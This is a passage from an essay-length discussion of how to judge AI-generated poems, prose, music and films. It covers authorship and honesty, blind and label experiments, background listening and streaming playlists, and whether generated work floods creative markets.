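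Watson (2026), in *Against AI Art*, describes a blogger who posted a real Monet, said he had generated it with AI, and asked why it was worse than a genuine one. Plenty of people explained its technical failures, but Watson was more impressed by Jon Gomm's reply that the point of art is the making and the object is only a conduit. People may care about the making, but the trick shows how badly they detect it, since they felt no connection to Monet while looking at his painting.

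Some of the complaint about AI-generated work is about honesty, and would apply equally to human work. James Frey sold *A Million Little Pieces* as a memoir of his addiction. In 2006 he admitted that he had invented parts of it, and his publisher offered refunds. Frey had written the book, and nobody would have complained if the publisher had sold it as a novel. Listeners don't feel cheated when they learn that a professional wrote a singer's love song, because they know this is common in the music business. Whether people have been deceived depends on what they were led to believe, so an honest label on AI-generated work prevents the deception.

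Other complaints remain even when everyone knows that AI made the work. During the 2024 Paris Olympics, Google ran an advertisement in which a father uses its Gemini model to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. The advertisement was open about this, and viewers disliked it so much that Google withdrew it. Chiang argues that they objected because people value a child's letter for being heartfelt, even if it is clumsy. Labeling the letter as AI-generated wouldn't make it express the child's feelings.

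But people can also be angry about unfair competition, whether or not anyone meant something by the work. In July 2023 the poet Lillian-Yvonne Bertram announced that a collection generated with an OpenAI model had won a chapbook contest. According to Reason's *'AI Bullshit' Makes Poets Mad*, the novelist Gabino Iglesias asked people to imagine working hard and then losing to an "AI chapbook". Bertram may well have meant a great deal by the book.

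So the argument from relationship is partly about honesty and partly about a kind of value that some art has. A false claim about the maker is a good reason to reject an entry, whatever its quality. If the claim is true, the lack of a human maker counts heavily against a work presented as testimony, such as a memoir, and very little against a dance track. It doesn't prove in either case that the work isn't art.

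### Three lines about bread

Suppose an editor receives this poem for an issue on bereavement:

> I still buy the bread you liked.
> It goes hard. I give it to the birds
> and buy it again on Friday.

In one version, a widow wrote the poem about her husband. In another, a man whose brother has died asked a model for forty poems about loss and chose this one. In the third, a program generates a poem every hour and sends it out, and the editor is the first person to read it.

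The words are the same in all three versions, and so is much of what a critic could discuss. The speaker keeps doing something useless, knows it, and describes it flatly. If the birds are sentimental in one version, they are sentimental in all of them. *Intention* (Patterson, 1990) explains that Wimsatt and Beardsley treated a lyric as the utterance of a dramatic character rather than an expression of its author's feelings. An editor who reads that way can judge the poem before reading the covering letter.

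The letter does change what the poem means, though. The lines don't mention a death, so the speaker could be divorced or have a son who has left home. If a widow wrote the poem, "you" is her dead husband, and a reader who thinks "you" is a son is missing something. Even Wimsatt and Beardsley allowed that an author's life can sometimes be evidence of what the words mean.

Because a woman wrote the poem, it is also testimony. She probably does buy that bread, and readers can admire her for noticing that this was the detail to write down. They can also write to her. If she offered the poem as fact and there was no husband, she lied to them.

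When the bereaved man sends the poem, "you" refers to his brother. He may never have bought the bread, so the poem isn't a record of his Fridays, and he would be lying if he said it was. But he can explain why he rejected the other thirty-nine, perhaps because they talked about grief and this one only mentions shopping. He deserves credit for recognizing the right lines, though not for inventing them. In a doctoral thesis, Dan Power claims that the only difference between generated and human poems is that generated ones are always assembled without intention and human ones are always written with it. That leaves out people like this man, who didn't write the poem but meant something by it.

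If the program sent the poem, "you" refers to nobody. The reader can take "you" to be a husband, a brother or a son without being wrong, and has no one to write back to. Knapp and Michaels would say that the lines aren't words. Beardsley would say that they have a meaning, and under Levinson's theory, the reader is left to imagine a mourner. Matravers and Chiang have their strongest case here, since nobody meant anything by the poem when it arrived.

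If the editor reads the program's lines, thinks of a particular subscriber who lost her husband in the spring, and prints them on the opening page, the editor has chosen them and now means something by them. The editor should then tell readers that a program produced the lines, because most readers of an issue on bereavement will assume that a mourner wrote them.

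## How the work is judged blind, labelled and in bulk

The three versions of the bread poem have the same words, so an editor who knows who sent it still has to decide whether it is good. Researchers test the quality of generated work in three main ways. In a blind test, people compare generated and human works without knowing which is which, so their answers can depend only on the works. In a label experiment, everyone gets the same work, but researchers tell some people that AI made it and others that a person did, so any difference in ratings comes from the label. Researchers can also compare a set of generated works with a set of human ones, which can reveal repetition that nobody would notice in a single work.

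Readers could prefer the bread poem in a blind test, rate it lower once they learned that a program wrote it, and then find that it was one of thirty poems in which a mourner keeps buying something for a dead person. Those results wouldn't contradict one another, and people are wrong to quote one as if it settled the others.

### Blind tests of writing

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each passage, the writer got 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what happens in a real passage. Three chatbots, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions.

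The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from an online panel then saw a human passage beside an AI one and chose the better written. In a separate task, they also saw the author's own passage and chose whether the human or the AI passage better matched its style. The writers never judged their own work.

To test a stronger kind of AI, the researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list. They trained a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passages the test was based on. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage.

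| Judges | Chatbot, style | Chatbot, quality | Trained on the author, style | Trained on the author, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 29 | 27 | 74 | 58 |
| 516 general readers | 51 | 57 | 80 | 70 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of these results as odds ratios, which look much more dramatic than percentages. Their ratio divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds. Because one passage wins whenever the other loses, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A passage that wins 74 per cent of the time has ordinary odds of about 2.85 to 1, which gives a ratio of about 8. The six- to eight-fold preference for human writing that Chakrabarty and colleagues describe among the trained writers therefore means that the writers chose the human passage a little under three times in four.

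Judging blind, the writers rejected the ordinary chatbots' passages but slightly favoured those from models given extra training on an author's prose. They therefore can't be accused of simply defending their profession. Style seems to be part of the reason their verdict changed. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 per cent of the chatbot passages but only 3 per cent of those from the models with extra training. Clichés explained about 16 per cent of the link between a passage's detector score and the writers' dislike of it, and almost none after the extra training.

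The result is easy to overstate, though. The human competitors were paid 75 dollars a passage to imitate another author's style and had 20 samples to work from, while the model that beat them was trained on all of that author's books. The authors they were imitating did not compete. Everyone also started from an outline of a real passage, so the test did not cover deciding what should happen, which is a large part of writing fiction.

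Tests of poetry usually ask whether readers can tell who wrote a poem, rather than which poem is better. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the best-known one in 2024. People with no expertise in poetry read poems by ChatGPT 3.5 and by poets such as Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath. They identified the source correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems more favourably. Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine.

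Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, tested readers with more training. They first spent seven months teaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poems in workshop style, introducing a principle, asking for drafts, criticizing them and asking for revisions. Then 32 humanities students and 18 graduates each classified six poems, three by the model and three by established poets. They labelled 54 per cent of the human poems and 52 per cent of the model's poems as human.

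With 150 judgments on each side, that apparent tie is consistent with a true gap of anything from 14 points in the model's favour to 18 points in the poets' favour. The model also never learned to keep up rhyme and metre, so a test with rhymed verse might have gone differently. A commercial publisher released a collection of Naomi Efron's poems, but Tohar and colleagues say their test doesn't establish that the poems are equal in literary value.

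### Blind tests of music

People who write about generated music often quote the streaming service Deezer's (2025) announcement that 97 per cent of listeners couldn't tell AI music from human music. Deezer had the polling company Ipsos play three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries. But the journalist Terrence O'Brien reported that people had to get all three tracks right to pass, so somebody who got two right counted as a failure. All three tracks were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). AI had made two of them, and the other came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

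If yes and no were the only possible answers, the pass rate of 3 per cent is much worse than chance, since someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right 12.5 per cent of the time. This suggests that listeners misread what they heard, perhaps taking a smooth AI track for a band and a 55-year-old recording for a machine. Three tracks in one genre can't support a claim about music in general. Deezer also promotes itself as the service that detects and labels AI songs, so the finding suits its business.

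*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used a more carefully designed test. It paired AI songs that users of the music generator Suno had posted on Reddit with human songs that independent artists had published by 2019, before such generators were on sale. Some pairs were random. In the others, the two songs were in the same genre and a program that compares recordings had rated them very similar. The analysis included only the 308 listeners who recognized a Beethoven symphony in a check at the end and had never heard any of the test songs.

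When listeners picked out one song as the AI song, they were right 53 per cent of the time on random pairs, which is no better than guessing, 66 per cent on similar pairs, and 75 per cent on similar pairs with lyrics. In 43 per cent of all answers, they said instead that AI had made both songs or neither, or that they couldn't tell. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years and people who already knew about AI music generators did better. Many of the comments were about the voices.

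The difference between the two kinds of pair is the most useful finding here for a judge. An AI pop song and a human metal track differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with AI. A strange vowel or a flat delivery stands out more when the two songs are similar. A juror who is unsure whether an entry is AI-generated will probably learn more by playing it next to the closest human song they can find than by listening to it repeatedly on its own.

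Cao cites a 2026 experiment by Chen and Collins in which listeners couldn't always tell AI pop songs from human ones. They rated the AI songs about as highly as the human ones for aesthetic experience and for communicating emotion.

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, played 152 people four one-minute instrumental clips, two by people and two by AI, each meant either to calm listeners or to liven them up. The human music tended to be better at producing the intended feeling, but listeners leaned towards preferring the AI music. With so few clips, the pattern might not hold for other music. (Ray Chaudhuri works for a company that makes wellness music, according to MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say*.) Petrova (2025), in *Scientists discover our bodies react differently to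 AI-generated music*, describes a similar split in an experiment with music under video. Viewers reported similar feelings with both kinds of music, but their bodies responded differently on measures of attention and arousal.

An experiment that measures which music people like may give a different result from one that measures whether the music had its intended effect. Someone choosing tracks for a relaxation class should care more about whether people relaxed.

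### How a blind result misleads

The results depend heavily on who the judges are. In the test by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the general readers preferred the ordinary chatbots' prose and the trained writers rejected it. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.08 when judging the quality of the chatbot passages, and the writers scored 0.41. This doesn't show that the general readers were wrong, and a paperback publisher should care a good deal about what they like. But a 57 per cent majority among people who barely agree is weak evidence of literary merit, and a prize jury shouldn't rely on it.

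Judging by short extracts favours whoever writes the best paragraph. A 450-word passage or a one-minute clip can't show whether a plot holds together or a song develops. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that the models of the time couldn't balance plot and theme over thousands of words, and expected that to change. A juror reading a generated novel can't rely on their result, because they didn't test novels.

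Selection also affects the results. Tohar and colleagues asked their finished digital poet for 30 poems and kept 20, partly to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics, then lost two of those to recording faults. This was reasonable, but it means the readers judged a selected group. The effect grows with the number of outputs to choose from, and the best of 100 from a mediocre generator will be far above its average. Presenting that one as what the model usually produces is misleading, but it is fair to use it in a claim about a person who used the model and picked well, since picking is part of that person's contribution.

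The human-written work needs the same scrutiny, because established poets' poems have also been through editors. Comparing them with unselected AI output would be unfair to the AI.

These tests used GPT-4, GPT-4o and songs posted up to February 2025, and companies have since replaced the models involved several times. A failure in one of the tests, such as Naomi Efron's trouble with rhyme, is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do at the end of 2026. A success is more likely to hold for newer models, although they can have a stronger house style than older ones.

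The most common mistake is to treat "indistinguishable" as "equally good". *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that tests of this kind confuse the two and reward imitation over creativity. A perfect pastiche of a 1970s rock band would pass easily, while a composer who did something new might fail because listeners would attribute the strangeness to a machine, as Porter and Machery's readers may have done with Eliot or Plath. Being able to tell two works apart doesn't show that one is better either, just as anybody can tell a harpsichord from a piano without that making one of them better. A researcher who wants to know about value should ask readers a week later which poem they would read again.

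### Films and critics who knew

Blind tests are harder to run with films, partly because festivals for generated films announce that the films are AI-generated. Most of the available judgments come from critics who knew this when they watched.

*The Everhalls* divided people who watched it on a phone, and festival screenings have divided critics in the same way. *I Went to an AI Film Festival* (2026) describes an evening in New York where the video company Runway showed ten shorts chosen from thousands of entries. Many looked just like human-made films and the crowd loved them, but the writer found them boring. Toronto Life's critic described most of a programme of AI shorts as incompetent, but picked out two that could have "comfortably blended in at a real film festival". One was Max De Donato's *Hard Dayzzz*, which follows a fly through a bad day to its death. *AI didn't ruin these films.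 It made them possible* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes expecting slop and being surprised by how much humanity was on the screen.

Three verdicts on different programmes, from people with different expectations, are hard to interpret. Thorbecke's counts for a little more because it went against what she expected, and so does the Toronto critic's praise, because the critic plainly disliked the rest. A festival could check the Toronto claim by putting *Hard Dayzzz* into an ordinary programme of shorts and asking the audience about every film. Boris Eldagsen did roughly the same with a photography competition when he entered *The Electrician* without asking the judges first.

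The complaint about boredom fits what the prose tests suggest. Each shot can look right, and viewers notice the fault only after several minutes, when nothing has built up.

### The same work with a different label

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) mentions earlier label experiments in which researchers played music by human composers and led listeners to believe that AI had made it. Wu and Holmes (2026) found that listeners who believed AI had made an instrumental piece were less likely to imagine a story while it played, and the stories they did imagine were less engaging. This was true even when a person had composed the music.

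In a second experiment by Porter and Machery, readers also rated poems lower when they were told that AI had written them.

The penalty doesn't always appear. Suqi Chia and colleagues randomly labelled AI-generated pop songs as human or AI. According to PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias*, the AI label didn't make people judge the songs more harshly. This can be consistent with Wu and Holmes's result, since people can rate a song labelled AI as highly as one labelled human and still imagine less while it plays.

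The penalty can be read as prejudice. The recording is the same whatever the label says, so a listener who marks down the melody after being told that AI made it has misjudged the melody. People made this kind of mistake when they found technical faults in a real Monet after a blogger said that AI had made it.

The other reading is that the label tells people a relevant fact. Someone who learns that a climber reached the summit by helicopter thinks no less of the view but thinks less of the climb, and that isn't prejudice. Wu and Holmes's results fit this reading fairly well. Listeners may imagine a story to a piece of music partly in response to a person who might have had something in mind, so it is hard to call them biased for doing it less when they think there was no such person.

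Experiments with false labels can't show whether listeners are biased against AI music or reasonably care whether a person composed it, because both predict the same result. A listener who reasonably cares will also respond less to a human piece if a researcher says AI made it. The penalty on human work therefore proves only that listeners believed the researcher, although people often quote it as proof of bias.

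It is more useful to look at which judgments an AI label changes. If the label lowers people's marks for rhythm or clarity, they are wrong, because neither has changed. If it lowers their marks for achievement, or for how much the work tells them about somebody's life, they are using the information sensibly. A fall in a single mark for "quality" could mean either. If people who dislike AI for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs, lowered their marks for melody more than others did, that would be good evidence of prejudice.

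I'd expect both to be at work in most juries.

A jury can mark the entries blind and write down its reasons, then learn how each work was made and mark again. This can separate its judgement of the work itself from its response to how the work was made. A juror who now thinks the rhythm is weaker should go back to the first mark. A juror who now thinks less of a poem that presents itself as a confession has a reason worth discussing, and how much that reason should count depends on the kind of work.

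### Works in bulk

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the writers who were least creative to begin with gained the most. But the stories with AI ideas were more like one another than the stories people wrote without AI help.

An invented example shows how stories can get better individually while becoming more alike. Suppose 100 people each write a story with a different plot, and readers give the stories an average of 5 out of 10. Then a model offers everyone a plot from the same stock of ten good ones, and the average rises to 6. Someone who reads one story gets a better one on average, but someone who reads all 100 meets each plot about ten times. That repetition is a problem for an editor putting together an anthology.

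Doshi and Hauser studied assisted works, since people wrote the stories themselves. The newer tests provide some evidence about generated works, although their designers were testing something else. Tohar and colleagues spent seven months giving the model its own voice, then had to remove near-duplicates from only 30 poems. This is mild evidence of repetition, because human poets also return to the same subjects.

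The detector results in the prose test are stronger. The chatbots were told to write like 50 very different authors, and Pangram still recognized nearly all of the passages as AI text, so they must have shared some feature of style that the instructions didn't remove. Training on a single author's books removed it, or at least hid it from the detector, so the sameness seems to come from the models' default style rather than from AI generation itself. But Chakrabarty and colleagues took only one passage from each trained model. Thirty passages from the Atwood model might be very similar, and the test couldn't have shown it.

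Brian Welk, a reporter for the film site IndieWire, saw the same problem in films when he watched six hours of generated shorts as a juror for the 2026 Reply AI Film Festival in Venice. gen-ai.news' *What I Learned Watching Six Hours of Gen-AI Short Films* (2026) summarizes his account. Certain visual styles recurred in films by unrelated people, and many films were dreamlike or surreal, which may suit the models' strengths and hide their weaknesses. Welk thought that watching so many in a row made these habits easier to see. The better films used the tools to carry out a particular idea and conveyed a person's point of view.

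The festival had more than 3,000 submissions and ten finalists, according to Semafor's *Filmmakers tout AI’s use in Hollywood at the other film festival*. Six hours isn't long enough to watch 3,000 films, so Welk presumably saw a shortlist, and the repetition remained after an earlier round of selection. That round could even have caused some of it, if the selectors liked dreamlike films.

His account also doesn't compare the films with human-made ones. Student films have their own conventions, and the Toronto programme's two films about children in war zones could easily have appeared at a festival without any AI. To find out whether generated films are more alike than other films, somebody would have to watch six hours of human-made shorts that had been through a similar shortlist, preferably without knowing which festival they came from.

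Welk's experience is a warning about judging films one at a time. A juror who sees a single dreamlike film will probably take the look as the filmmaker's idea, but after twenty of them, the juror has reason to ask whether the filmmaker chose that look or the model supplied it. The same question applies to *The Everhalls*. Dev Walker says that his videos come from his dreams, but Welk also saw generated films drift towards the surreal. Neither the film alone nor a blind test can settle where the look came from, though Walker's rejected shots might.

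## Is the work attended to or left in the background?

Festival jurors watch each film from beginning to end, but other people mostly come across generated songs and clips while working, driving or scrolling. Some critics think generated work will never get a more attentive audience, and they argue that work made to be heard or seen without attention is not art.

The argument that AI-generated work is content because people will leave it in the background combines a prediction about audiences with a judgement that art needs their attention. Listening figures can support or undermine the prediction, but not the judgement. Critics have to argue for the judgement from examples, and the best examples are much older than AI.

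### Benjamin and Adorno on distracted audiences

In *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, the German critic Walter Benjamin (1935) called it a commonplace that the masses want distraction while art demands concentration. He thought film had changed how people attend to art, because a viewer can contemplate a painting, but a film cuts to the next shot before anyone can settle on the current one. Benjamin compared this with architecture, which people take in mostly through habitual use and seldom by looking at it closely. He thought a distracted film audience could similarly learn, through habit, to perceive in a new way and even to judge what it saw.

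Yang (2026), in *当AI进入片场，电影开始失去幕后* (roughly, "When AI comes on set, film starts to lose its backstage"), extends Benjamin's argument to endless scrolling, short video and feeds of generated clips. Yang thinks these train people to expect shorter and denser stimulation, and that cinema can no longer count on people's longest stretches of attention. Yang's view is plausible, though Benjamin was more hopeful. People get something from living in a well-planned house even when they don't look at it, but it is much less clear what they get from four hundred clips in an evening.

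In *The Culture Industry*, a collection that begins with an essay from 1938, Adorno agreed with Benjamin that people watch films distractedly, and said they listen to popular songs the same way. But he thought distraction did more harm to music, because a distracted listener can't hear a piece as a whole. People notice a catchy interval or an unusual instrument, forget the rest, and later suddenly recognize the tune. Adorno called this the regression of listening. In his account, hit songs are so alike that listeners can't bear to concentrate on them, and eventually they lose the ability to concentrate.

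Adorno said commercial jazz could work only because nobody attended to it. That describes a sleep playlist rather well, but jazz was his main example, and people now listen closely to dance records from those years. He also thought interviews with listeners couldn't test his theory because their answers would only repeat what the music business had taught them, an argument that protects the theory from almost any evidence against it.

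### Music written to be ignored

The French composer Erik Satie had worked as a café pianist, playing while people ate and talked. Potter, in *Erik Satie's musique d'ameublement and Max Jacob's Ruffian toujours, truand jamais*, describes how Satie turned this into a genre he called furniture music. In 1917 he wrote two four-bar pieces for players to repeat as often as needed. One was for a lunch or the signing of a marriage contract. His publicity text promised music that "doesn't tire you out".

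In March 1920, musicians played new music by Satie during the intervals of a play at a Paris gallery. An actor asked the audience to behave as if the music did not exist. People hurried back to their seats and listened, even though Satie shouted at them to talk and walk around. Potter suggests that live players are hard to ignore. Listeners could also recognise a tune, because the second interval piece parodied Saint-Saëns's *Danse macabre*.

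In the liner notes to *Ambient 1: Music for Airports* (1978), which Smithsonian Magazine's *Music for Airports Soothes the Savage Passenger* quotes, Brian Eno complained that the makers of canned music removed all doubt and uncertainty from it, and with them everything interesting. He wanted ambient music instead to suit many levels of attention without enforcing one, and to be "as ignorable as it is interesting". He assembled the album from tape loops, kept it above or below the pitch of speech and allowed for interruptions by announcements.

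LaGuardia Airport in New York played Brian Eno's *Music for Airports* for a short time in 1980, and travellers said it made them uneasy and sounded like funeral music, according to MusicRadar's *The album was played in LaGuardia Airport for a brief period*. Attentive listeners have responded better to it. An essay on OUPblog argues that the album never quite stays in the background, because no track settles into a rhythm. A listener who stops waiting for a melody can follow the way a piano note dies away, or notice the strangely flat voices.

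Satie and Eno both made art for inattentive use, so work meant for the background can be art. One could still make a narrower judgement against music stripped of anything that might reward attention, as Eno did. Such music was already a large business before anyone could generate it from a prompt.

### Playlists for sleeping and studying

By the end of 2017, Eno had largely disappeared from Spotify's "Ambient Chill" playlist, along with other well-known musicians. Tracks from Epidemic Sound, a Swedish company that supplies stock music for videos and advertisements, had replaced them. In *The Ghosts in the Machine*, Pelly (2025) traced such changes to a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content, which the company described internally as "music commissioned to fit a certain playlist/mood with improved margins". A source told Pelly that Spotify's research had found that many users weren't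 looking for particular artists and just wanted a soundtrack for their day.

By 2023, the team in charge was monitoring several hundred playlists, and more than 150 of them, including "Deep Focus" and "Bossa Nova Dinner", consisted almost entirely of these cheaper tracks. Many of the artists were invented. In 2022, the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* found that about twenty songwriters were using more than 500 artist names. The fictional biography of one such artist, Ekfat, described an Icelandic beat maker who had trained at the "Reykjavik music conservatory".

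Pelly relied on internal records, company messages and former employees. Spotify denies encouraging staff to add the tracks or trying to increase their share of streams, but it doesn't dispute that the tracks are on the playlists.

A jazz musician who made some of them told Pelly that the production company sent links to the playlists it was aiming for, and he wrote similar tunes while lying on his couch. A group then recorded about fifteen in an hour or two, nearly all in one take. The usual instruction was to play simpler, and he said the goal was to be "as milquetoast as possible". This is still music made by people, and it counts as art by the lenient definitions. But the company was asking the musicians to take out the things Eno wanted to keep.

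### Why a generator can do this job

The jazz musician said the work felt like answering a prompt, with a range of right answers and a much larger range of wrong ones. A song generator can take the same brief with little change. For a focus playlist, the averaged choices that Chiang complained about are more or less what the client wants. Nobody expects the artist to tour or give interviews. The tracks also have no singer, and listeners in the test by Figueiredo and colleagues often commented on voices when they tried to identify AI songs.

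Success is also easy to automate, because nobody has to love the music. Pelly told KQED that a streaming service can recommend music people like or music they are statistically unlikely to skip. A bland track may do very well if it is judged only by how rarely people skip it.

One former Spotify editor told Pelly that AI could probably make such tracks already. Epidemic Sound planned to give its composers AI tools but promised that technology would never replace them. Myndstream, another supplier Pelly names, supported Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's experiment on calming and energizing music, according to MIT Media Lab, and Myndstream's head of music wrote the creative briefs. Listeners in that experiment leaned towards the AI music, so a company that cared mainly about whether listeners skip tracks could reasonably switch to AI. However, Pelly didn't report that Spotify had replaced its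 suppliers' musicians.

### How people use generated work so far

The prediction that people will leave generated work in the background may overstate how much they play generated music at all. In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) found that 93 per cent of AI music on Spotify gets few plays or none, and that recommendations rarely include it. The people behind it release large numbers of tracks in several genres and hope for a hit. Many tracks by new human musicians also go unplayed, so this does not prove that listeners are rejecting AI in particular.

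A few AI acts have found large audiences. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that The Velvet Sundown, a "band" on Spotify, passed a million monthly listeners in 2025 before its operators confirmed that AI had made the music. Wu and Holmes thought one of its songs would be an adequate soundtrack for a road trip. But a monthly listener is anyone who played one track in the past four weeks, perhaps in a playlist while doing something else, so the figure doesn't show how many people knew the band's name or came back for another song.

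Young people may hear a lot of generated music outside the streaming services. *60% of Gen Z in America now listen to AI music weekly* (Wieduwilt) reports a Morgan Stanley survey in which 60 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they listened to AI music, for an average of three hours a week. They mostly heard it on YouTube and TikTok, where songs often accompany videos, which fits the prediction. But people are poor at recognizing AI music, so the three-hour figure is a guess, and respondents may have missed some AI music and mistaken other music for it.

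The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) summarizes three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe that come closest to evidence on repeat listening. When asked in general, 88 per cent of people preferred human-made music. Within a minute of listening, they rated an AI song as highly as the same song labelled as human-made, but they were still 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse it by replaying it, exploring the artist or sharing it. Poe's explanation is that they don't want to be seen liking it, which accounts for reluctance to share a song better than reluctance to replay it alone at home. The studies also measured stated intentions and didn't check whether people played the song again.

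Even less evidence exists about how people watch video. Microdramas are serials in very short episodes that people watch on their phones. According to *Caixin* figures cited in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026), at least 120,000 came out in China in the first quarter of 2026, or over 1,300 a day. AI generated more than 95 per cent of them, up from almost none a year before, and some cost as little as 3,000 dollars. These figures don't show how many people finished a series or whether they were doing something else while watching.

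Ganglani contrasts this with *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a generated science-fiction thriller that cost 1.5 million dollars and had taken about 180,000 at the Chinese box office by late October. The contrast suggests that people will watch generated video for a few minutes but won't buy a ticket and spend a whole evening on it. One flop is weak evidence, though, since many films with human casts also lose money. Viewers of two generated films for Singapore's National Day must have paid some attention to the story, because they complained about awkward dialogue and lifeless characters, as Lim noted in The Straits Times.

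The word "background" also hides a difference in how much attention people give a feed of clips and a focus playlist. Someone listening to "Deep Focus" gives the music almost no attention for two hours, while someone watching a microdrama may give each ninety-second episode complete attention. Yang's worry about dense stimulation applies only to the viewer, and Adorno's worry about half-listening fits the playlist listener better.

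Streaming companies could fill some of these gaps with data they already hold. According to Pelly, Spotify's editors could see skips, likes and saves for each playlist on an internal dashboard. Even a perfect completion rate wouldn't prove that people were paying attention, since listeners who have fallen asleep don't skip tracks. Saves and searches for an artist by name would be better signs that somebody had noticed the music.

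### Bach in the kitchen

One reply is that people also play Bach while they cook, without thinking of his music as filler. On this view, a work doesn't become worse because its audience only half hears it. Telemann published a large collection in 1733 as *Tafelmusik*, music for the table, and musicians now perform it in concert halls. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, some participants judged AI music partly by the situation in which they would play it.

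The reply is right about individual works but weaker on how people come to use them. A listener who plays the "Bossa Nova Dinner" playlist has chosen background music but not the tracks. Pelly argues that streaming services gain financially when listeners stop noticing who they are hearing. A musician whose Epidemic Sound pieces appeared under his own name told her that playlist listeners rarely looked for his other music. Someone who half hears Bach while cooking can look for more of his music, but a listener who enjoys Ekfat and looks up the artist will find a fictional Icelander.

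### The second encounter

Someone judging a work usually can't observe how its audience behaves, but they can read, watch or listen to it twice to find out whether it contains anything for an attentive person to notice.

1. Meet the work as its audience would, by playing the track while cooking or watching the clip in a feed, and write down whatever stays in the memory.
2. On another day, attend to it from beginning to end with nothing else going on, and write down what is new.
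3. Do both with a human-made work of the same kind, if possible without knowing which is which.

The comparison matters because concentration makes most things more interesting. Even a refrigerator's hum has a rhythm if you listen closely enough. The notes should be specific, like the OUPblog writer's remarks on piano notes and voices, and should distinguish details that contribute to the whole from those that don't. On a second viewing of a generated film, a juror might notice that an object in the first scene explains the last one, or that the building behind the hero has a different number of windows in every shot. One viewer said that *The Everhalls* falls apart under analysis, and a juror who agrees should be able to identify the moment when it does.

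This is a test of merit, so a work can fail it and still be art in the classifying sense. A sleep track that fails can also be useful, because a sleeper may want a piece with nothing to notice. But failing is a reason to keep the track off a shortlist for a composition prize, whether a person or an AI made it.

Satie's furniture pieces would probably fail a test of attention. *Furniture Music*, a book chapter about them, says that an active listener soon gets bored because each piece repeats one short fragment. The pieces are interesting for the idea of asking an audience not to listen, which has occupied musicians for a century. So the judge also has to ask whether anyone was exploring an idea by making the work dull. Someone who filled a playlist with generated tracks to see whether a streaming service would notice could defend it on those grounds, but a supplier who did it to save on session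 fees could not.

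## Does generated work flood the market?

A juror can play a track twice before judging it, but nobody can do that for a streaming service that takes in tens of thousands of generated tracks a day. Many people who dislike generated work object to this quantity more than to any particular song or film. Their objection is an economic argument in five steps:

1. Models bring the cost of making one more work close to zero.
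2. People therefore publish many more works.
3. Audiences have about as much time and money as before.
4. Each existing work gets a smaller share of that time and money, which is dilution.
5. Good work becomes harder to find among the rest.

The early steps of the argument that generated work floods the market are hard to dispute. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has listed 445 books written by ChatGPT on Amazon and tries to add ten a week. Some have never sold a copy. Few people would keep writing books by hand with those results, but a generated book costs so little that Johns can continue until one sells.

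A bigger supply doesn't necessarily dilute the market, though. A million tracks that nobody plays take no listening time from other music, so existing works lose out only if people, or bots posing as people, choose the new ones. The dilution argument is also about the total amount of generated work, so it doesn't count against any single work. *The Everhalls*, for example, takes two minutes of a viewer's time, like any other two-minute film.

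### Search costs and lemons

Economists use "search cost" for the time, money and trouble of finding something suitable. Suppose 100 new mysteries come out each month and a reader would enjoy ten of them. If she tries books at random and gives each one ten minutes, she needs about ten tries, or 100 minutes, to find one she likes. Then 200 generated mysteries arrive, five of which she would enjoy. She now has 15 good books to find instead of ten, but they are spread among 300, so finding one takes about 200 minutes.

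Whether generated books make a reader worse off depends on how she searches for books. If she reads only authors she already likes, they don't affect her. A debut novelist is much worse off, because a first book has no following to help it stand out.

"The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, showed that hidden quality can also drive good products out of a market. Suppose half the used cars for sale are worth 10,000 dollars to a buyer, half are lemons (bad cars) worth 2,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about the average, 6,000 dollars. Owners of good cars who want at least 8,000 won't sell, so only lemons are left, and buyers who realise this offer 2,000. The good cars go unsold, even though their owners and the buyers would gladly have traded at 9,000.

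Readers and listeners may not know when a work is generated. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels, none of which disclosed whether it contained AI text. In November 2026 Deezer reported that 57 per cent of people had fully generated tracks in their playlists, while 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. If readers and listeners grow wary of every unfamiliar name, good newcomers may find no audience and give up.

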